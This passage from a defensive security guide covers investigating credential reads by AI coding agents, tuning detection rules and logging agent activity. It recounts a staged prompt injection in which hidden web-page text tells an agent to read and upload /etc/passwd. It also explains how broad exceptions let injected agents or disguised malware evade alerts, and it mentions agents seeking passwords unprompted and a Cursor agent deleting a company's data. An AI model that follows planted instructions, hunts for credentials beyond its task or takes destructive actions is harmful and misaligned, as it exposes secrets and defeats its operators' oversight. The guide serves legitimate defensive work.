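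4. Use the process tree to check for the agent's own login, code from the project, or an intruder operating the agent. If one of these fits, record it and leave this sequence.
5. Ask the developer about the task, then trace the command through the session record.
6. Revise the estimate, and reconsider any containment step that the new estimate would change.
7. Record one of the four verdicts below.

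| Verdict | When to use it | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The developer wrote a message that covers the read, and the agent did nothing further with the secret that the message didn't cover | Close as expected activity, and replace the credential if the transcript exposed it |
| Injected | Outside text contains the instruction, and the agent's actions follow it | Open an incident, replace every credential the session could have exposed, and find other agents that read the same text |
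| Agent-initiated | The record is complete, and neither the developer nor any outside text called for the read | Close without an attacker, tell the developer, and limit what the agent can reach |
| Undetermined | Important evidence is missing, or what remains fits more than one explanation | Record the competing readings, the missing evidence and the containment, then close with conditions for reopening |

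Any of these verdicts can be wrong, including "requested". The analyst should reopen the case if:

- someone tries the old password after its replacement, or uses the credential from an unfamiliar machine;
- the same agent login token appears on two machines, which Silverfort considers a strong sign of theft;
- another laptop produces the same command after its agent has read the same page or repository;
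- somebody finds planted text in a page, project file or memory file that the session used;
- a missing transcript or an earlier copy of the page turns up;
- the developer says that they pasted the prompt, or withdraws their confirmation;
- file events show that something other than the agent software edited the session record.

The source of any attempt to use the old `deploy-prod` password needs checking before anyone declares an attack. If the attempt came from the company's own build server, the most likely cause is a script that somebody forgot to update.

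## Changing detection rules and logging before the next alert

An analyst who had to write "undetermined" because nobody saved a web page will have the same problem next time unless something changes. The company has to decide in advance which agent activity should raise an alert, what to record with it, and which credentials the agent can reach.

### Suppressing alerts from known agents

Most credential alerts under coding agents are harmless, so there is a reasonable case for no longer raising them when the parent process is a known agent. If an investigation takes half an hour and a missed attack takes 200 hours to deal with, investigating every alert saves time only when more than one in 400 is an attack. The invented rate of one in 200 from the earlier examples is above that threshold, but Intezer's rate of 0.02%, or one in 5,000, is far below it.

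Agents are also easy to recognise. In the forum post *FP*, the Rapid7 rule fired on Claude Code's search for Python because it treated the asterisk in `Get-Command python*` as part of a disguised command name. The parent process was a signed `claude.exe`, and the environment contained the `CLAUDECODE` variable. The command line included a temporary file whose name began with `claude-pwd-ps-`, which Claude Code uses to track the shell's current folder between tool calls.

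The team set the rule to ignore any command line containing that file name. They considered also requiring Claude Code's folder in the parent's path, but found the file name sufficient, and the post reports no problems so far.

The exception covers much more than the search for Python because, according to the same post, every PowerShell command from Claude Code has this marker. If planted text led the model to run a command with a disguised name, the rule would ignore that too. Malware outside the agent could also copy the marker into its own command line. Checking the parent's code signature would make copying harder, but it wouldn't help with an injection, because a hijacked agent is still the genuine signed program. A safer exception would require both the signed parent and the exact Python search, so that other disguised commands still raise an alert.

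A mistaken exception like this may do little harm in a rule about command names, but in a credential rule it would suppress the alert whichever of the six explanations was true.

Elastic's keychain rule has a more reasonable exception, for the password manager Keeper. Keeper is designed to read passwords, and text on a web page can't easily make it do something else. But the rule's investigation guide also suggests excluding development tools by process name if they regularly need the keychain. A team that did this for Codex or Claude Code would exempt a program that can take instructions from almost anything it reads.

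### Tuning some rules and keeping others

Sophos recommends tuning some rules for known agents but letting others keep firing, because the activity they detect is risky whoever started it. It has already tuned one execution rule that is more than five years old. The rule catches PowerShell commands disguised with a particular kind of text formatting, and agents now write commands in a similar style.

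The Hacker News (2026) reports a more detailed version of this advice from Sophos. A team can narrow noisy execution rules by the agent's parent process, by its workspace or temporary folder, or by the reputation of the site it downloads from. Rules about browser passwords and Windows Credential Manager should stay active.

Some of these three ways of narrowing a rule are safer than others. When Codex tried to download Python from python.org, an exception based on the site's reputation would have allowed the download but blocked one from an unknown server. An exception based on the parent process would have allowed both. A folder is probably the weakest condition, since any program running under the developer's account can usually write there. It makes sense to require at least two of the three conditions, and to include the site's reputation whenever the rule concerns a download.

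Even a careful split can miss a theft that starts with an execution step. In the attack that Hall and Engelbrecht built, Claude Code ran a setup script that opened a shell for the attacker. If the company had exempted all of Claude Code's child processes from its execution rules, the attacker's shell would have been exempt too.

Exceptions also tend to grow. Version 4 of Elastic's rule for AI tools ignored the file `Local State` only when Claude opened the copy in its own folder. Version 8 ignores it when any listed agent opens it anywhere in Windows' roaming application data folder. Many desktop applications keep a `Local State` file there, which can contain the key that protects their saved cookies. Chrome's copy still raises an alert. The wider exception presumably prevents many harmless alerts, but an injected agent could now open another application's file without triggering the rule.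 A team should give every exception an owner and an expiry date, and test it against both the harmless and the injected version of an alert.

### Using the agent's presence as context

A known agent in the process tree can also be a reason to look at an alert sooner. Elastic has two rules that use this approach. The first, a low-level rule, records the programs that an agent starts, including routine ones such as `git status`. Elastic advises using those records as background on timing and process ancestry until secrets, tunnels or programs that survive a restart appear. The second rule looks for more serious alerts among the agent's descendant processes.

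In February 2026, one alert from Elastic's endpoint software was enough to trigger the second rule. Its query, as published by Elastic (2026), looked for an AI tool among the ancestors of the process that had caused the alert, and raised a new alert with "critical" severity if it found one. The version that Elastic (2026) updated on November 25 runs every five minutes and works like this:

1. It collects endpoint alerts and process starts from the last nine minutes.
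2. It finds processes whose parent has a name such as `claude`, `cursor` or `codex`, and notes the parent's ID.
3. It keeps the alerts whose process has one of those IDs among its ancestors.
4. It drops alerts from nine named rules, including two about credential access by AI tools.
5. It groups the remaining alerts by agent process and raises a critical alert if a group contains at least two different detections.

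The February version had no minimum of two and excluded only four rules, but those already included the two credential rules. Elastic probably excluded the credential rules because their alerts already identify the agent.

Suppose a general endpoint rule flags the keychain read in the constructed alert. The two versions would then behave as follows:

| What happens under the agent | February version | November version |
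|---|---|---|
| A general rule flags the read, and nothing else happens | Alert | No alert |
| The agent repeats the same read five times | Alert | No alert |
| A general rule flags the read, and another flags an upload two minutes later | Alert | Alert that groups both detections |
| One of the two excluded credential rules flags the read, and a general rule flags the upload | Alert for the upload only | No alert |
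| A general rule flags the read, and another flags an upload half an hour later | Alert for each | No alert |

"No alert" applies only to this extra rule. The original alerts are still in the queue.

The February version would catch more of these cases, but it would also mark a single harmless detection as critical. On a laptop where an agent works all day, that could soon produce many unnecessary critical alerts. The November version is better for deciding which alerts to open first, but it can miss a slow theft or one in which an excluded rule caught the first step. An analyst therefore shouldn't treat the absence of a critical alert as evidence that a credential read was harmless.

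Neither version separates a developer's request from an injection, since both use only alerts and process starts. But using ancestry to raise an alert's priority is safer than using it to suppress one, because a suppression rule could hide malware that calls itself `claude`. Under Elastic's rule, the false name would make the malware more likely to be noticed.

Two other kinds of rule are worth adding because they detect events before the credential read. Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* describes a rule that fires when an unfamiliar program changes an agent's settings, for example to add a malicious MCP server. This rule helps to identify an intruder or code running beneath the agent. The security company Sysdig offers rules that fire when an agent starts with arguments that weaken its protections. Those alerts are harder to interpret because developers often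 choose such arguments themselves.

The main drawback of this tuning is the time it takes, because someone on the team has to review the exceptions whenever an agent changes its file names or the way it starts commands.

### Recording the model's traffic alongside system events

Detection rules can't recover an instruction that nobody recorded. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a program that records the instruction and its effects on the same machine. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. AgentSight works in four steps:

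1. One eBPF program attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt the agent's network traffic. It copies outgoing text before encryption and incoming text after decryption, so AgentSight has the model's prompts and responses without any change to the agent.
2. A second eBPF program records process starts, file opens and network connections. It keeps only events from the agent and its descendants.
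3. AgentSight links each model response to later events. It checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response, and whether a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the event.
4. It gives the combined record to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. That model returns an explanation and a confidence score.

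Zheng and colleagues tested this with a staged prompt injection. They asked a coding agent to download and build a C program whose README linked to a web page containing hidden instructions to read `/etc/passwd`, a Linux file that lists user accounts, and send it to an outside server. The instructions described the command as a required build step.

AgentSight recorded the chain from the page to the upload and merged 521 events into 37. The second model gave the chain a high attack score and flagged that the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

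In the injected keychain case, a record like this would put the attacker's paragraph, the `security` command and the upload on one timeline. It would also preserve the text the agent sent to the model, so an analyst wouldn't have to guess whether a page was still in the context window after compaction.

The test covered a single attack, with no matching harmless build and no developer who had asked for the file, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Matching a command to a response shows that the model issued the command, but the analyst still has to infer which part of the prompt caused it. If a developer takes ten minutes to approve a command, it falls outside the half-second window, and AgentSight has to rely on process ancestry and matching text.

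Zheng and colleagues ran their tests on Linux, so a company with Macs would need another way to collect the same data. Where it works, the method could help separate a developer's request from improvisation and injection. If a hook read a credential, the read would appear as a system event without a matching model response. The agent's routine read of its own login token would look the same.

AgentSight caused little slowdown. Three ordinary tasks took between 0.4% and 4.9% longer with it, 2.9% on average, although Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with it and three times without. Privacy is a bigger concern, because the company would store everything the developer typed and everything the agent sent to the model, including any password that a command had printed.

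### A log that exposes later edits

*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) measured how often secrets ended up in the logs of 45 GitHub Copilot sessions, recorded on Khan's workstation between April and October 2026. Of 102,233 records, 1,326 from 16 sessions contained text that looked like a credential. Many were repeats, and the 208 most certain matches contained only five different tokens.

Only 44 of the 1,326 records came from developers' prompts. In 654, the agent had put the text in one of its own messages, and in 628 it had passed the text to a tool. A company that masked secrets only in developers' prompts would therefore miss nearly all of these copies.

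Soei's prototype avoids the problem by leaving out prompts, messages, commands and tool output before it saves anything. It stores what kind of event happened, when, in which session and whether it succeeded, with file paths in disguised form. It then connects the records in a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data, and even a tiny change in the data gives a different one. Each record's fingerprint also depends on the previous record's:

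```
fingerprint of record n = SHA-256(fingerprint of record n−1, contents of record n)
```

SHA-256 is a standard method for calculating a record's fingerprint. If someone changes record 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Khan and K S altered one record in the middle of the log, and the check detected the change. The log was 15.2 MB, compared with 76.1 MB for the original transcripts, and checking all 42,398 events took about a third of a second.

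A hash chain on the laptop gives limited protection. An intruder who controls the laptop could change a record and recalculate every later fingerprint, or cut off the end of the log. The company can detect such tampering if it regularly sends the latest fingerprint to another machine. The chain also can't show that a record was true when Soei wrote it.

Leaving out the text is a serious drawback for credential alerts. Soei's log could confirm that the agent made a tool call at 14:05, which helps to separate a command the model issued from a hook or the agent's routine login, but it couldn't show whether the request for the password came from the developer or a web page.

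A company could keep the full text in a protected place and store only a fingerprint of each prompt and tool result in the log. In the requested version of the keychain alert, the analyst could then check whether the developer's message at 14:04:51 was there at the time or someone added it later. The fingerprint should use a secret key, since otherwise someone could guess a short prompt or password and check the guess against the fingerprint. Soei's design has fingerprints for files but not for prompts. The fingerprints would take little storage, but someone would have to manage the key.

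The study can also help a company decide how long to keep logs. Khan and K S found 292 cases in which one session read a file that another session had last changed, with a median gap of 8.8 days. If an attacker's text had entered through the earlier session, a company that deleted logs after a week would have lost the record of its source in more than half of these cases. All 292 cases come from one person's work, so the typical gap elsewhere could be quite different.

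### Anthropic's server copy

In August 2026, Anthropic extended its Compliance API to Claude Code. Companies use this API to retrieve records of their employees' Claude use. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes the coverage as a beta for Enterprise customers.

Anthropic's technical documentation, *Retrieve session transcripts*, explains that the company records the conversation on its own servers as requests arrive from the laptop. This requires no extra software on the laptop, and an intruder who edits the local session record doesn't change the server copy. The transcript includes prompts, responses, tool calls and the text of tool results. Anthropic keeps it for six years by default, compared with 30 days for the local record.

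In the injected keychain alert, the server copy should therefore contain the attacker's paragraph even if someone had deleted the local file. An analyst needs to know several things before relying on it:

- By default, the API returns only the first 10,000 bytes of a tool result. If the planted paragraph is near the end of a long page, the analyst has to request a higher limit, which can be about 1 MiB.
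- Project instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` appear as ordinary text with the role "user", and so can the contents of skills. As with local records, that role doesn't prove that the developer typed the text.
- Messages from the same request to the model share one timestamp, and the transcript doesn't list the project folder or details of the machine. The analyst has to match it to the EDR record mostly by the command and the approximate time.
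- The transcript omits the model's reasoning, the system prompt and the settings for MCP servers.
- It marks the point where the agent software rewrote or compacted the conversation, which helps in judging whether the model still had a particular page in front of it.

Anthropic also checks part of the history. When Claude Code sends earlier messages back to the model, the API labels an assistant message `client_asserted` if it doesn't match a response Anthropic has on record. This could reveal that someone edited an old response before resuming a session. But the label applies only to the assistant's messages, so a forged message in the developer's name wouldn't be labeled.

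The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) lists local hooks, local configuration and models from other companies as gaps in the API's coverage. The article promotes the approach of Token Security, which sells tools for governing AI agents, but Anthropic's documentation supports the point about hooks. The transcript doesn't include activity on the laptop that never reaches Anthropic's servers.

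An analyst who has both records can look for keychain reads that appear in the EDR record but have no matching tool call in the server copy. Such a read suggests code running beneath the agent, or the agent's own login if the item is its token. The Compliance API can also help distinguish a developer's request from the agent's improvisation or an injection, because it usually includes both the developer's messages and the text the agent read.

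A missing session is harder to interpret because the API leaves out Claude Code sessions that use a Claude Console API key or run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, as well as sessions under a zero-retention agreement. Neither an intruder who ran Claude Code with their own key nor a developer who had permission to use Bedrock would leave a transcript in the company's account. New messages can also take a few minutes to appear.

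The transcripts create a privacy problem for the company, even though it doesn't have to store them itself. Anthropic doesn't mask credentials or personal data in them, so the `deploy-prod` password could remain readable for six years. A shorter retention period would limit this. The company could also let analysts open a transcript only to investigate an alert, and tell developers that this can happen.

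### What other products can record

OpenAI lets companies export Codex's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and MCP activity through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending logs to a company's own systems. The export also shows which network requests Codex's proxy allowed or blocked.

A company has to set up logging before an alert occurs. Codex's log export is off by default, and it omits the text of prompts unless the company changes a second setting (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Governance APIs*). A team that turns on only the export could find during an investigation that it knows when the developer wrote to Codex but not what they wrote.

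OpenAI's Enterprise customers can also get Codex logs from its compliance platform. In December 2025, OpenAI described these as files that are available within minutes and can't change after publication, which would make them useful if someone had edited the records on the laptop. OpenAI gives its own Codex logs to an AI triage agent, which, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI’s Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions*, separates expected behaviour, errors and real threats. Those categories roughly correspond to a developer's request, an agent's improvisation and an attack, but an analyst would still need to check the text on which the triage agent based its answer.

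Cursor requires more work. Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring* says its audit logs leave out prompts, agent responses and generated code, and recommends using hooks to record them. Cursor says companies can also use hooks to log tool calls or block commands, and can distribute the hooks with the software that manages employees' laptops.

Elastic wrote such a hook for its own staff. The 280-line script records every tool call, and Elastic's existing endpoint software sends the records to a central database. The script has logged more than 13 million tool calls from over 1,100 machines. An analyst can find out with one query which machines had an agent that read a private key file last week.

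A company that wants to find planted text should have its hook also save what the tools returned. It should also keep a list of its own hooks so that an analyst can tell them from an attacker's.

GitHub added a similar option for Copilot in July 2026. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes how a company can send prompts, responses and tool calls directly to its security log system. For most companies, this built-in logging is probably easier to maintain than their own script.

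EDR vendors are trying to combine the two records. *SentinelOne's Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is 'Flying Blind'* (Alspach, 2026) is an interview with SentinelOne's product chief about a product the company announced in October. Corde says the product can follow an agent from the first prompt through every later action and detect when the agent departs from what the user wanted.

This could save an analyst much of the manual matching, and it addresses the right question. But the interview gives no error rates, and an agent can depart from the user's wishes either by improvising or by following an injected instruction. A company considering such a product should test it on pairs of sessions like the two keychain records, which have the same command and differ only in the source of the instruction. It should also check whether the product saves the pages and files the agent read, because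 an injection usually begins after the first prompt.

### Making a request look different from an attack

Better logs help an analyst find the instruction. A company can also change the developer's machine so that ordinary requests no longer cause the same credential reads that an attack would.

If the agent ran under its own account, such as `agent-dev`, the EDR record would show which commands it ran and which the developer typed. The agent also couldn't open the developer's keychain without the keychain's password. Malware running in the developer's account would normally have no access to the agent's login token, which would address much of the weakness Silverfort found.

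This measure helps distinguish an intruder in the developer's account from activity under the agent. It doesn't distinguish a developer's request from the agent's improvisation or a prompt injection, since all three would run as `agent-dev`, and it wouldn't expose an intruder who typed into an agent that was already open. It mostly takes developer time, because both accounts need access to the project and some development tools assume that one person owns all the files.

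A deployment server could issue short-lived passwords, each valid for 15 minutes and a single deployment, and log each one outside the laptop. Any attempt to use a password later or from another machine would suggest that it was stolen through an injection or by an intruder. An agent that was only improvising would be less likely to make such an attempt.

Containment becomes easier too, because the password may have expired before the analyst opens the alert. But a short lifetime doesn't prevent quick damage. The Cursor agent at PocketOS deleted the company's data in nine seconds, so limiting what the token could do would have mattered more. Someone also has to build and maintain the system that issues the passwords. If the passwords expire too soon, developers will lose time to failed tasks, and each authentication error may prompt the agent to look for a different credential.

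**A sandbox without stored secrets.** A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. The company would keep the deployment password outside the sandbox and give the agent access to a small program, often called a broker, that carries out approved deployments. The agent sends deployment requests to the broker, which uses the password without showing it to the agent. A developer's ordinary request then produces a deployment record but no keychain read.

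Docker (2026), which sells controls of this kind, argues that limits should apply where the agent runs, because a clever prompt can get around advisory rules. Docker also sends a record of each decision to the customer's security logs, so an analyst could see that the sandbox blocked an upload. Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* recommends listing secrets in a `.cursorignore` file. This is quicker to set up than moving the secrets out of the agent's reach, but less safe, because the agent may find another way to open an ignored file.

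The sandbox helps to distinguish a request to deploy from cases where something went looking for the password. It could take a lot of developer time at first, because every legitimate use of a credential needs a route through the broker. A developer who finds the broker too restrictive may copy the password into a project file, which would undo most of the benefit.

**Managed settings** are controlled by a company, and a developer can't override them. The Hacker News reports that Claude Code's managed settings take priority over user and project settings, and suggests using them to disable permission bypass. OpenAI lets companies enforce similar requirements in Codex. If a developer's setting conflicts with one, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the developer. Companies can also list the MCP servers they allow, and Codex then checks a server's name and identity before enabling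 it.

A list of allowed servers helps rule out one kind of code running beneath the agent. Disabling permission bypass gives the analyst more approval decisions to examine, though a click still doesn't show that the developer asked for the action. If the bypass flag appears and works on a machine where the company had disabled it, someone may have changed the settings or installed another copy of the agent. This is worth investigating, though an impatient developer is a more likely cause than an intruder. Disabling bypass also means more interruptions for developers, unless the company uses something like Claude Code's auto mode to approve low-risk commands.

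Suppose the company in the constructed alert had made these changes. The agent runs as `agent-dev`, its keychain contains only its own login token, deployments go through the broker, and the company logs prompts, tool calls and tool results. The six explanations would then usually look like this:

| Explanation | What the security team would see |
|---|---|
| The agent software read its own login token | A successful read of that item by `agent-dev`, with no tool call |
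| The developer asked for a deployment | A deployment record from the broker and no keychain read |
| The agent looked for the password on its own | A failed lookup, with no message or outside text that called for it |
| Planted text steered the agent | A failed lookup after the agent had read text calling for it, perhaps followed by a blocked upload |
| Code ran beneath the agent | A failed lookup with no tool call |
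| An intruder was at work | A successful read in the developer's own account, or a prompt that the developer didn't write |

The attempted lookup is now useful evidence, whereas on the original laptop its likelihood ratio was close to 1. Suppose that, with the broker in place, 5% of developers' requests involving the password still lead the agent to try a direct lookup, compared with 60% of injections (both figures are invented). The ratio would then be 12, which would raise an analyst's estimate of the chance of injection from 5.8% to about 42% before they opened the session record. The password would also still be safe, so the analyst would have less need to hurry.

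These figures compare an injection only with a developer's request. An agent improvising after a failed deployment might try the lookup just as often as one following planted text, and both attempts would look the same in the process record. To tell the two apart, the analyst would still need the log of what the agent had read.

A company that can't do everything at once should probably start by disabling permission bypass and logging prompts and tool results. Both mostly involve changing settings, although Cursor also needs a hook. Separate accounts and a broker take longer, so it makes sense to introduce them first for credentials that open production systems or customer data.
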